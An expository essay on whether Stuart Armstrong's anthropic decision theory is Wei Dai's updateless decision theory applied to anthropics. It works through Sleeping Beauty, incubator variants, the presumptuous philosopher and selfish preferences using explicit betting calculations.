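# Is Armstrong's anthropic decision theory just updateless decision theory applied to anthropics?

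## Sleeping Beauty, anthropic probability and updateless decision theory

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a method for choosing what to do when an agent does not know which of several copies it is, or which moment of its life it is in. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong published it in 2011 and revised it in 2017. The computer engineer Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. Dai meant UDT as a general theory of decisions, but it also covers cases involving copies and lost memories, and treats them much as ADT does. Readers have therefore asked Armstrong what ADT adds to UDT.

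Both theories apply to anthropic problems, where an agent is unsure which of several observers or moments it is, or where its own existence is relevant to the answer.

### Two answers to Sleeping Beauty

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her, and at each one the experimenters ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

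In the incubator variant, a machine tosses a coin and creates one person on heads, or two identical people in identical rooms on tails. Beauty can defend an answer by saying that she is sticking to what she would have wanted on Sunday, before the coin toss, but the people in the incubator did not exist then.

Everyone agrees that the non-anthropic probability of heads, the probability before anyone takes account of existing in the resulting world, is 1/2. They disagree about how Beauty should use it once she finds herself awake.

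Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Sleeping Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each world and then treats herself as a random observer within it. Heads gets probability 1/2, and each of the two tails wakings gets 1/4. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random member of all possible observers. She multiplies each world's non-anthropic probability by the number of observers in it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Heads has weight 1/2 × 1 and tails has weight 1/2 × 2, so heads gets probability 1/3.

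Both SSA and SIA have awkward consequences. Suppose the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. Under SSA, her probability for heads rises to 2/3, because she had given 1/2 to heads and Monday and 1/4 to tails and Monday. This holds even if the coin is fair and won't be tossed until Monday night. SSA also needs a "reference class", a rule for who counts as an observer, and nobody has a good one. SIA gives a sensible 1/2 on Monday, but it goes wrong in cosmology. If physicists find two theories equally likely, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, a follower of SIA should favour that theory by a trillion to one before anybody runs an experiment. Nick Bostrom made this objection with his "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment.

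### What the probability leaves open

In a betting version of the problem, the experimenters offer Beauty a ticket at each waking that costs *c* dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She wants to maximize her total winnings over all wakings. Her top price depends on more than her probability of tails, because she will reason identically at both tails wakings and so make the same decision at each. She must also decide whether to count only the ticket in front of her (individual control) or every ticket she buys by the same reasoning (joint control).

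With SSA and joint control, the expected gain from buying is

½ × (−*c*) + ½ × 2(1 − *c*) = 1 − 3*c*/2,

which is positive for any price below 2/3 of a dollar. With SIA and individual control it is

⅓ × (−*c*) + ⅔ × (1 − *c*) = ⅔ − *c*,

which is positive below exactly the same price. Her top price in all four cases is:

| | Individual control | Joint control |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | $0.50 | $0.67 |
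| SIA (tails 2/3) | $0.67 | $0.80 |

The other two combinations cost her money. If she uses SSA with individual control, she refuses a ticket at 60 cents, although buying at every waking would lose her 60 cents on heads and make her 80 on tails, an average gain of 10 cents per run of the experiment. If she uses SIA with joint control, she buys at 75 cents and loses an average of 12.5 cents per run, because she counts the second tails waking twice, once in the probability and once in the stakes.

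So a probability for heads does not determine an action. Two people can disagree about whether that probability is 1/2 or 1/3 and still place identical bets. If the goal is to choose an action, we may not need the anthropic probability.

### Dai's way around the probability

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, made that suggestion to a mailing list eight years before UDT. He objected to the use of a reference class. He imagined an oracle that answers questions but is not sentient, so most proposed reference classes exclude it. The oracle searches all possible worlds for instances of itself that face the same question. It works out what would follow if all those instances gave a particular answer, does this for each possible answer, and gives the one with the best consequences. Dai argued that a person facing a bet on a coin can do the same, without needing to ask how probable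 heads is.

Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, replied that people use anthropic reasoning to find things out, whereas decision theory is for getting what one wants. Dai answered that "anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory", since otherwise nothing would constrain how one reasons. That seems too strong, because Bayes' rule constrains beliefs whether or not anyone bets on them. The decision procedure does not depend on Dai's claim, since its expected utility calculation does not use Beauty's opinion about the coin when she wakes.

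Dai turned the idea into an algorithm in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. This first version now goes by the name UDT1. The agent is a program S. It receives an input *x*, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and it returns an output. Worlds are programs too, and a world may run S on *x* once, several times or never. When S returns *a* on input *x*, it does so everywhere that any world runs S on *x*. The choice also fixes the result of any other program that is logically bound to give the same output, such as a predictor's accurate model of S. Stripped down, the rule is to choose the action *a* that maximises

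Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, given that S(*x*) = *a*),

summed over all worlds *w*. Here U measures how good a world is by the agent's lights, and P(*w*) is the prior, the probability that the agent gave to *w* at the outset. The agent never replaces it with the probability of *w* given *x*. That is the "updateless" part.

(Dai's own formula is more general, because an agent may be uncertain about what follows logically from its choice. He handed that job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and admitted that how to build one is an open problem. For Sleeping Beauty the logic is easy enough that this hardly matters.)

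An updateless agent still uses evidence, because the input determines which worlds its choice can affect. If a world never runs S on *x* and contains nothing that depends on the result, it contributes the same amount to the sum whatever *a* is, so it doesn't affect which *a* is best. In Dai's example, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true colour. An updateless agent gives red a probability equal to the share of red balls among those remaining, exactly as a Bayesian would.

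The two differ on a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a hypothetical and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money because it has ruled out the tails world. But under the prior probabilities, agents that pay average $5,050, ending up with either $0 or $10,100, while agents that refuse always end up with $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, are inconsistent over time here, because agents that follow them refuse when Omega asks but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

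Beauty can now decide whether to bet without a view about where she is. Both tails wakings supply the same input, so a single output buys one ticket in the heads world and two in the tails world. The sum is again 1 − 3*c*/2, and the 1/2 in it is the non-anthropic probability. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from November 2010, puts this as "You're all your copies at once." Until Beauty learns whether it is Monday or Tuesday, she acts as if there were no fact of the matter.

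This approach does more than avoid the choice between SSA and SIA, because updating can cause trouble even where the two agree. Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014), which sets out a simplified UDT for anthropic problems, gives an example. Omega makes a million copies of someone and tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. On heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. On tails, one wakes in a green room and the rest in red ones. Omega asks the copies in green rooms to name heads or tails. If their answer matches the coin, humanity flourishes. Otherwise, Omega wipes it out.

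Both worlds contain a million people, so SSA and SIA agree that a copy who sees green should think heads about a thousand times likelier than tails. If the copies act on those odds, each as though the decision were wholly its own, they all say "heads", and humanity dies in 999 cases out of 1,000. An updateless agent simply compares 0.999 for "tails" with 0.001 for "heads" and says "tails". A commenter objected that an updating agent should claim only a share of the responsibility when others decide along with it. This works, because taking a millionth of the responsibility in the heads world brings the odds back to 999 to 1 in favour of saying "tails". But it again relies on individual control, which the agent has had to choose to suit the way it updates.

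### From single actions to whole policies

In February 2010, Dai reported a bug in UDT1. Suppose Omega copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, tells each its number, and asks each to pick A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same.

Copy 1 runs UDT1 and asks what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. Perhaps it implies that copy 2 chooses A as well. Then by symmetry B goes with B, and both get nothing whatever they do. Or perhaps it implies that copy 2 chooses B. Then A and B look equally good to copy 1, so it may as well take A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning, also takes A, and they get nothing. (One could build a UDT1 agent whose mathematical intuition happens to contain the right pairing from the start. It would win, but only because its designer had solved the problem for it.)

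The repaired version, UDT1.1, has the agent put its input aside and compare whole policies, meaning complete maps from inputs to outputs. There are four here. Two of them send 1 and 2 to different letters and earn $10 for each copy. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie between those two in the same way, and each then looks up its own number in the policy they have both selected. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out as a formula. For every map *f* the agent computes

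EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where *E* runs over the possible histories of the worlds and M(*f*, *E*) is the weight that the agent gives to history *E* if it implements *f*. It finds the best map *f*\* once, without looking at any input. On receiving *x*, it returns *f*\*(*x*).

In Sleeping Beauty the repair changes nothing, because Beauty gets the same input at every waking and a policy is therefore just a single action. The repair matters when the copies can tell themselves apart, but it relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Dai left open what agents who differ in either should do.

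### How the two theories came about

Dai came to UDT through anthropic puzzles. His 2012 *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* has ten entries. The first is Sleeping Beauty, and the second is indexical uncertainty in general, meaning uncertainty about who, where or when one is. Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, the standard examples in decision theory, come last. In a comment under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he called anthropic reasoning "my original reason to start thinking in the 'updateless' direction".

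Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates UDT1 to 13 August 2009 and UDT1.1 to February 2010. Dai did not leave the anthropic application for others to find, either. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a post of his on anthropic reasoning in UDT for 3 September 2009, three weeks after UDT1. Armstrong came to the subject early in 2011 with a LessWrong post on updateless anthropics, in which he described his approach as essentially a rephrasing of UDT. His paper on anthropic decision theory and a series of posts explaining it followed in October and November of that year, and the revised paper in September 2017. (In LessWrong threads from around 2010, "ADT" can also stand for "ambient decision theory", a different proposal that grew out of UDT and has nothing to do with Armstrong's.)

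In 2017 a reader of Armstrong's post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* asked him why people should be talking about ADT at all, when UDT1 came out first and UDT1.1 had already improved on it. The answer depends on what would make the two theories the same. They might give the same answers wherever both apply. They might also derive those answers from the same assumptions, which is a further claim, because in Sleeping Beauty people who give heads a probability of 1/2 can place the same bets as people who give it 1/3. To be one theory under two names, they would also have to cover the same cases.

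## How anthropic decision theory decides, and the same sums in UDT

When the agents are unselfish copies of one another, Armstrong and Dai get the same decisions, as two short sums show. They justify the sums differently. Dai writes the agent as a program and counts how often each world runs it. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, derives the sums from assumptions about how consistent agents behave.

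### Three principles

In 2011 Armstrong called these assumptions axioms. The 2017 revision has three of them, under new names:

1. Anthropic diachronic consistency: an agent can commit its later selves to a decision.
2. Irrelevant outside details: how a problem arose makes no difference to what the agents in it should decide.
3. Irrelevant inside details: if two problems have the same linked decisions, with the same utilities attached to each, agents should decide the same way in both.

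("Diachronic" means over time. Linked decisions are, roughly, decisions that have to come out alike, such as those of two identical copies with the same information.)

Diachronic consistency, in the 2011 wording, means that if an agent has the same knowledge and preferences at two times, the earlier version will never give up anything of value to change the later version's decision. Without it, Beauty might want on Sunday for her later selves to accept a bet that gains her 10p on average, but foresee that they will refuse. She would then pay up to 10p for a device that forces them to accept, and anyone who could predict her change of mind could make money from it.

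In a comment on *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, Armstrong's LessWrong post of 3 November 2011, a reader objected to the words "same knowledge". Beauty may know something on waking that she didn't know on Sunday, in which case the axiom doesn't apply to her. If she rolls a die at each waking, for instance, her chance of rolling at least one six is 1/6 on heads and 11/36 on tails, so a six looks like evidence for tails. The reply was to drop the requirement of equal knowledge and apply the axiom to "conditional decisions", meaning mappings from information to decisions. Armstrong restated the axiom this way in the paper too. Beauty can then decide on Sunday what to do if she rolls a six and what to do if she rolls anything else, which is a policy in the sense of UDT1.1, published by Dai in 2010.

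Irrelevant outside details is for problems that have no Sunday, such as the incubator. Irrelevant inside details lets us apply the answer to one problem to another with the same structure. Its main use is for selfish copies, who want different things. Neither of the sums below depends on it. It is hard to object to for unselfish agents, because a Beauty devoted to hugging sick orphans and a Beauty devoted to drowning kittens (both are Armstrong's examples) should pay the same price for the same bet.

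### Beauty's coupon

Armstrong's coupon works like the ticket in the earlier betting version: at each waking Beauty can buy one for £*x*, and it pays £1 on tails. Suppose that all her winnings go to a cause, and that each extra pound does the cause as much good as the last. On Sunday she reasons that on heads, one later self will buy one coupon and lose £*x*. On tails, two later selves will buy one each, and the cause will get 2(1 − *x*). If they buy, the expected gain is

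½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive for any price below £2/3. By diachronic consistency she can commit her later selves to buying below that price, and so they buy.

The ½ in this sum needs no argument about anthropic probability, because on Sunday Beauty knows who she is and what day it is, and everyone agrees that a fair coin nobody has seen land has a ½ chance of tails. The 2 comes from her knowing that both tails selves will have the same information and goals, so they will make the same choice.

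Now suppose that the gains from the two tails wakings average out instead of adding up. Armstrong gives a case where this happens naturally. Beauty takes her winnings as textbooks, which she has to read on the spot, and a week after the experiment she wakes again and puts what she has learned to use. On tails the amnesia drug wipes out Monday's reading, so two wakings leave her with only one lot of knowledge. Her Sunday sum is

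½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and she commits her later selves to buying only below £1/2. The principle is the same as before, as is the probability. Only the way the gains combine has changed.

In the incubator variant, nobody exists before the coin toss, so nobody can commit the copies to a decision in advance. Armstrong instead appeals to the principle that irrelevant outside details shouldn't change a decision. A copy in the incubator has the same information as a woken Beauty, is offered the same coupon, and has the same number of fellow copies in each world. The only difference is that Beauty existed on Sunday, before the toss. If that difference is irrelevant to the decision, the copies should also buy the coupon below £2/3 when their gains are added and below £1/2 when the gains are averaged.

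In 2011 Armstrong covered this step with two axioms that he regarded as equivalent. According to the "outside agent" axiom, if another copy with the same goals and information existed outside the experiment, it would never pay to change what the copies inside decide. This imaginary copy plays the same role as Beauty on Sunday. According to the "total agent" axiom, identical agents with the same knowledge and preferences decide as if they were a single agent controlling all their decisions. Armstrong admitted that some people might find the outside agent axiom too strong, because it assumes that adding or removing a copy doesn't change the right decision. That worry seems fair. Someone who thinks that a created person learns something from existing, which Beauty doesn't learn from waking, would reject the step and need another argument to accept the incubator result.

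### The same coupon as a program

Dai wrote his examples in *Towards a New Decision Theory* as short computer programs that call the agent's algorithm S, and the coupon problem can be written the same way. There are two world programs, each with a prior of ½. The heads program calls S once, on an input that amounts to "awake, and offered a coupon for £*x*". The tails program calls S twice on the same input. If S returns "buy", the heads program ends with a loss of *x*, and the tails program ends with two gains of 1 − *x*. If S returns "refuse", there is no gain or loss in either.

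If the agent's utility function adds the gains together, the expected utility of "buy" is ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*). If it averages them, the expected utility is ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*). These are Armstrong's two sums, and each term has a counterpart:

| Term | In ADT | In UDT |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | The non-anthropic probability of each result | The prior weight of each world program |
| −*x* | The one waking on heads | The one call to S |
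| 2(1 − *x*) | Two linked wakings, with gains added | Two calls to S, with gains added |
| 1 − *x* | Two linked wakings, with gains averaged | Two calls to S, with gains averaged |

Adding the die roll gives UDT1.1 six inputs and 64 policies to compare, but it doesn't change the prices. Take the rule "buy when I roll a six". On heads Beauty follows it with probability 1/6. On tails she has two chances to follow it, so on average she buys a third of a coupon. If her gains add up, the rule is worth

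½ × (1/6)(−*x*) + ½ × (2/6)(1 − *x*) = (1/6)(1 − 3*x*/2),

which is positive at the same prices as before. The same is true for every other face, and the averaging sum shrinks by a factor of six in the same way. So the roll may be evidence, in some sense, but it gives her no reason to change her price.

Dai's approach needs no extra step to handle the incubator. A world program that begins with Beauty going to sleep on Sunday can contain the same calls to S and the same payoffs as one that begins with a machine building a person. If it does, S has the same best output in both. Armstrong assumes a principle about outside details that is already part of Dai's setup. But to get this result, Dai had to assume that an agent should weigh worlds by its prior even when it has no earlier self that ever held that prior.

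### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher follows SIA, so he tells the physicists they don't need to test their two theories, because he thinks the one with a trillion times as many observers is almost certainly true.

Dai took up the case in September 2009 and added some stakes. The experiment costs a dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume the larger universe, and they turn out to be wrong, someone later builds a power plant on the false theory, and it blows up and kills a person. Dai gave each theory a prior of ½, and assumed that worlds where the larger theory is true call the agent's algorithm about a trillion times as often. Suppose *n* copies of the agent face the choice in the smaller universe, and let *D* be the value of a life in dollars. For an agent that counts everyone's welfare, skipping the experiment is worth

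½ × *n*(1 − *D*) + ½ × 10¹²*n*,

so it skips the experiment unless a life is worth more than about a trillion dollars. It behaves just as the presumptuous philosopher recommends, without ever believing that the larger theory is more than 50% likely.

Armstrong used a bet. In the form of a coupon, it costs £*x* and pays £1 if the larger universe is the real one. Let the larger universe hold *N* times as many philosophers. A philosopher who is a total utilitarian, meaning that he wants the largest sum of welfare, knows that all the others will reason as he does. His sum is

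½ × *n*(−*x*) + ½ × *Nn*(1 − *x*),

which is positive for prices below *N*/(*N* + 1). That amounts to betting on the larger universe at odds of *N* to 1. In UDT, *n* and *Nn* are the numbers of calls to S, and nothing else in the sum changes.

The result depends on the number of philosophers, which need not grow with the number of observers. Armstrong points out that if each universe could contain only one presumptuous philosopher, the two theories would be equally likely under SIA. The betting calculation gives the same result, since *N* is then 1 and the philosopher pays at most 50p, and so does counting the calls to S.

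Armstrong was more comfortable with the result than Dai. He thought that the paradox had gone, or at least that what remained was no stranger than any other expected utility calculation with very small probabilities. If a win benefits *N* times as many people as a loss harms, an altruist should care about it *N* times as much. In Dai's version, the agents skip the experiment, which saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person they kill. He compared this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Torture vs. Dust Specks", a thought experiment about whether a tiny harm to a vast number of people can outweigh the torture of one.

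Armstrong's defence works well for his own bet, where the gains and losses are sums of money of similar size and adding them is natural. Dai's version is harder to accept, because many people doubt that any number of saved dollars can make up for a death. Neither UDT nor ADT settles whether it can.

### Which ethics goes with which odds

Dai concluded more generally that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. He saw a few ways to respond. Someone with firm views about probability and weak ones about morality could adjust their morality to fit, and someone more confident about morality could adjust their views about probability instead. Or one could decide that beliefs and values shouldn't depend on each other this closely, and that the whole approach is a mistake. Dai said he had gone back and forth between the first two responses. At one point he had argued for discounting people's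 welfare by a measure based on complexity, which would keep a huge universe from dominating the sum.

He did not work out which ethical views lead to which bets. Armstrong did, and his results for the coupon come to this:

| What Beauty wants | Top price | Bets as if using |
|---|---|---|
| To advance a cause, regardless of anyone's personal welfare | £2/3 | SIA |
| The highest total welfare, of everyone or just of her copies | £2/3 | SIA |
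| The highest average welfare of her copies | £1/2 | SSA |
| Her own welfare only (by a separate argument) | £1/2 | SSA |

The second row requires less altruism than it may seem to. Beauty can want a chocolate bar for herself and not for Snow White, as long as she doesn't mind which Beauty gets it.

The table may explain why people have argued for so long. Armstrong thinks they tend to picture Sleeping Beauty as selfless and the presumptuous philosopher as selfish. If so, they could consistently find odds of 2 to 1 sensible for Beauty and odds of a trillion to one absurd for the philosopher, because they have two different agents in mind. He offered no evidence for this guess beyond its fit with the intuitions, but it is more specific than anything that follows from Dai's remark alone.

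It would be a mistake to read the rows as fixed personality types. The Beauty with the textbooks is as selfless as they come, and she bets at SSA odds because the drug destroys half her gains. An average utilitarian also has to say whose welfare goes into the average. Suppose the world contains *k* other people whom the bet doesn't affect, and Beauty averages over everybody. On heads the loss is *x* shared among 1 + *k* people, and on tails the gain is 2(1 − *x*) shared among 2 + *k*. Her top price becomes

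2(1 + *k*)/(4 + 3*k*),

which is 50p when there are no outsiders, 57p with one, about 65p with ten, and very nearly £2/3 on a planet with billions. So an ordinary average utilitarian on Earth would bet like a total utilitarian. Armstrong noticed this drift in 2011 and compared it to the way that SSA gets closer to SIA as its reference class grows. The third row is therefore about a Beauty who averages over her copies and nobody else.

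The results in the first three rows were already implicit in UDT. Any UDT user could have derived them by putting each utility function into Dai's sum, though Dai had not done so.

### Two definitions of ADT

Armstrong's principles support particular decisions, but he also wanted a general procedure, which he defined in 2011. The agent first finds all the decisions linked with its own. It then maximises expected utility as if it controlled all of them at once, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds.

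This is very close to the November 2010 account in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. There the agent gives each possible universe a fixed weight. When it faces a decision, it finds all its copies facing the same decision, across all the universes, and makes the choice that leads to the greatest total utility, weighted by universe. The two procedures are described almost identically, except that anthropic decision theory uses the term "linked decisions" rather than "copies facing the same decision".

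In the 2011 paper, two agents' decisions are linked if both agents can prove that they will decide alike, even after taking into account that they know about the link. Armstrong contrasts this with coincidence, as when Beauty and a stranger would both pick up a £20 note from the pavement. If Beauty left the note, the stranger would still take it, but her copy would leave it too. Agents must take their knowledge of the link into account because some links break when an agent relies on them. An agent might work out that another program will choose as it does, act on that, and so choose differently from the other program, which did not reason this way.

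This definition also gives ADT a kind of reference class, consisting of all the decisions linked to the agent's own. In SSA someone has to choose the reference class before calculating, whereas in ADT it follows from which decisions are linked. Dai's agent does something similar when it identifies the relevant copies by finding where a world runs S on the same input.

The 2011 text has one real departure from UDT. Armstrong explains that its "objective probabilities" are the priors after each agent has updated them, by Bayes' theorem, on how likely it was to observe what it did, which a UDT agent never does. The coupon problem gives agents nothing to update on, but Fallenstein's case of the million copies in green and red rooms does. A copy that updates on seeing green says "heads", even if it treats the linked copies' answers as its own, and as a result humanity almost always dies.

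The agent avoids this if it chooses a conditional decision before it looks at the walls, so that the later update doesn't affect what it does. Armstrong also counted precommitments as decisions, because he wanted ADT agents to survive Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver will take a starving man to town only if the driver expects to be paid on arrival, but a selfish man who can't commit in advance will have no reason to pay once he is there. An ADT agent commits in advance to paying, so the driver takes it to town. A UDT agent also reaches town, but it needs no separate rule about precommitments because it doesn't discard the worlds where the driver leaves it behind.

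The revised 2017 definition uses a "linking", a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, for example that they both buy or both refuse. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that is willing to adopt it too, then maximises its expected utility given that linking, again with the non-anthropic probabilities.

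This changes nothing for identical copies. Two copies of one deterministic program with the same input will choose alike whatever they believe, so the linking "we choose alike" is trivially self-confirming. Given that linking, buying the coupon is still worth 1 − 3*x*/2 or ½ − *x*.

Even so, the 2011 wording is closer to UDT. Under it, the agent works out which decisions are already linked to its own, as Dai's agent does when it looks for programs that must return the same output. Under the 2017 wording, agents can create a link by adopting it, and an ADT agent is defined partly by how it would treat other ADT agents. Dai's algorithm has no step for adopting links. It leaves the question of which agents are linked to its mathematical intuition subroutine, including the hard cases where agents are similar but not identical.

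## Selfish agents and agents who are not identical

The Beauty in the last row of the price table cares only about herself and pays £1/2, while the others so far have cared about a cause or about all their copies. Her preference is indexical, meaning she states it with "me", so two identical copies can hold the same preference and still want different outcomes.

Selfish preferences are awkward for UDT because Dai's utility function ranks whole worlds, and nothing in a world marks one of its inhabitants as "me". When Armstrong released his paper in 2011, Dai commented that UDT can't handle selfish preferences until someone converts them. "Give me that chocolate bar" would have to become "give that chocolate bar to X", where X is a detailed description of the speaker's body. Dai wasn't sure whether to convert such preferences, build a theory that handles them directly, or reject them as a kind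 of insanity. He had hoped to find the answer in Armstrong's paper, but he thought the answer it gave was wrong.

### Dai's objection

Diachronic consistency doesn't help a selfish Beauty, because her later selves want different things. *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong, 2011) avoids this problem by comparing her with a Beauty who averages over her copies. Both face the same worlds and the same linked decisions, and if they buy the coupon, both lose *x* on heads and gain 1 − *x* on tails. By the principle of irrelevant inside details, the selfish Beauty therefore also pays up to 50p.

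Dai asked what a selfish Beauty in the incubator should pay for a ticket worth $1 on heads after she learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands. The 2011 argument seems to give 50 cents, since at price *x* she gains 1 − *x* on heads and loses *x* on tails. But it also gives 50 cents before she learns her room. Dai said that these prices can't both be right, because someone could use them to make her lose money with probability 1.

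He didn't describe the scheme, but this one works. A bookie sells her the heads ticket for 50 cents and, for 8 cents, a second ticket that pays 40 cents if she is in Room 2. The second ticket should look like a bargain to her, because she gives Room 2 a probability of a quarter, which makes the ticket worth 10 cents. The bookie then tells her which room she is in. If it is Room 1, the bookie buys the heads ticket back for 50 cents, and she loses the 8 cents she paid for the other. If it is Room 2, the coin must have landed tails, so the heads ticket is worthless. She has paid 58 cents and collects 40, so she loses 18 cents.

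Armstrong replied that the news about the room changes what a selfish Beauty wants, as well as what she knows. Before she hears it, either tails copy could be her, so a promise to buy in Room 1 has only half a chance of costing her anything on tails. The promise is worth

½(1 − *x*) + ½ × ½(−*x*) = ½ − 3*x*/4,

which is positive below 67 cents. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she stops caring about the copy in Room 2, and her price falls to 50 cents. She is safe if she keeps the promise. If she breaks it, Armstrong conceded, she may be open to exploitation.

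Dai tried again with an example that involves no copying. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed, and tells the other one the opposite. If you are selfish and hear "heads", you should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong also got 99 cents, by averaging over all 100 people. But Dai read the 2011 argument as averaging only over the people who might be "me", which here means those who heard "heads". Every one of them gains on heads and loses on tails, so the price is 50 cents. An agent that reasoned this way would ignore any evidence that didn't completely rule out a world. In an infinite universe, where every observation happens to somebody, it would ignore all evidence.

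Armstrong's first thought was that the calculation should allow for "heads" being a much commoner thing to hear in the heads world, and the two of them moved to a private chat. The difficulty disappears if "me" is one particular person throughout. That person hears "heads" with probability 0.99 if the coin landed heads and 0.01 if it landed tails, so the rule "buy if I hear heads" is worth

½ × 0.99(1 − *x*) + ½ × 0.01(−*x*) = ½(0.99 − *x*),

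and the price is 99 cents. Dai's figure of 50 cents comes from choosing a new "me" after each observation.

Dai drew a similar distinction in *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post prompted by Armstrong's paper. One way to build a selfish agent is to have it start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. This is close to Armstrong's 2011 Beauty, who stops caring about Room 2 when she hears that she is in Room 1. Dai pointed out that such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and would want to rewrite itself. The comments discuss a simpler case, in which an egoist is about to be copied and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that the copy will be generous, but the copy, if it is the same kind of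 egoist, takes the one unit.

The way to make an agent selfish that suits UDT is to write a description of the agent into a fixed utility function when the agent is created. Such an agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but Dai noted that people can't work this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter thought a pointer could replace the description, much as a position in a computer file picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same computer.

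### Two kinds of selfishness

In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), the LessWrong user Beluga argued that a selfish person in the incubator should pay up to 67 cents for the tails ticket instead of 50. Beluga imagined a gnome in each cell before the coin toss. If a human appears in its cell, the gnome adopts that human's goals. A human is twice as likely to appear on tails as on heads, so by Bayes' theorem a gnome that sees one should assign tails a probability of 2/3. It should therefore advise the human to pay up to 67 cents, and Beluga saw no reason for a selfish human to ignore the advice.

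The gnomes give bad advice to utilitarians, though. They tell average utilitarians to pay 67 cents and total utilitarians to pay 80, but under UDT they should pay 50 and 67. A commenter traced the mistake to the gnome whose cell stays empty. That gnome cares about nothing, while a utilitarian cares how things go even in worlds where she doesn't exist. Like the gnome, a selfish person may not care about those worlds, in which case the gnomes' advice suits her.

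Beluga then argued the other side, that an egoist could say whoever would have been in her cell if the coin had landed differently is no more "her" than her neighbour is. She could then decide as an average utilitarian would and pay 50 cents. Perhaps both kinds of egoist were coherent.

Armstrong came round to this view. His October 2014 post "'Solving' selfishness for UDT" describes two possible people, Jack and Roger, either of whom might be the one created on heads. If Jack doesn't care about worlds where he doesn't exist, he pays up to 2/3. If in those worlds he cares about whoever most resembles him, he pays up to 1/2. Armstrong thought it pointless to argue about which of these is real selfishness, because they agree in all everyday cases. A reader objected that people who agree about sparrows and crows can disagree about whether a penguin is a bird, and there may still be a best answer.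 The objection is fair, but UDT can calculate without that answer once someone specifies which preference the agent has.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, calls the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. They are identical except for their names, and neither knows which she is. On heads, the incubator creates one of them, each with equal probability. On tails, it creates both. If they pay *x* for the tails coupon, Sleeping Beauty values the three possible worlds as follows:

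| World | Probability | Psychologically selfish | Physically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | 0 |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

The psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever exists on heads, since that person is psychologically the same as her. The physically selfish agent cares only about the body called Sleeping Beauty. Neither cares about the other copy on tails. The first gets ½ − *x* and pays up to £1/2. The second gets

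¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − 3*x*/4,

and pays up to £2/3. Her sum is exactly half that of a total utilitarian, so on her own she decides the same way, although in an agent with mixed motives the physically selfish part would pull only half as hard.

The paper doesn't go back to Dai's heads ticket, but its three worlds are enough to answer him. On heads, whoever exists is in Room 1. On tails, Sleeping Beauty is equally likely to be in either room. Before she knows her room, the heads ticket is worth ½(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*) to her if she is psychologically selfish and ¼(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*) if she is physically selfish. If she buys only on hearing "Room 1", the tails loss is half as likely to fall on her, and the ½(−*x*) in each sum becomes ¼(−*x*). Her top prices for the heads ticket are:

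| | Room unknown | Told "Room 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically selfish | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Physically selfish | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Dai's Beauty paid 50 cents in both columns, but neither of these agents does. If someone sells the first agent a heads ticket for 50 cents and tries to buy it back in Room 1, she asks for 67 cents to make up for the times she is in Room 2 with a worthless ticket. The second agent won't pay more than 33 cents to begin with. The scheme no longer works because the names aren't tied to the rooms, and learning her room doesn't change whose welfare she cares about.

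### Whether the names are only a translation

Replacing "me" with a name largely does what Dai asked for in 2011. "Money for me" becomes "money for Sleeping Beauty", which is a fact about worlds. UDT can then give the same prices by weighting each world by its prior, so the calculation needs no new theory.

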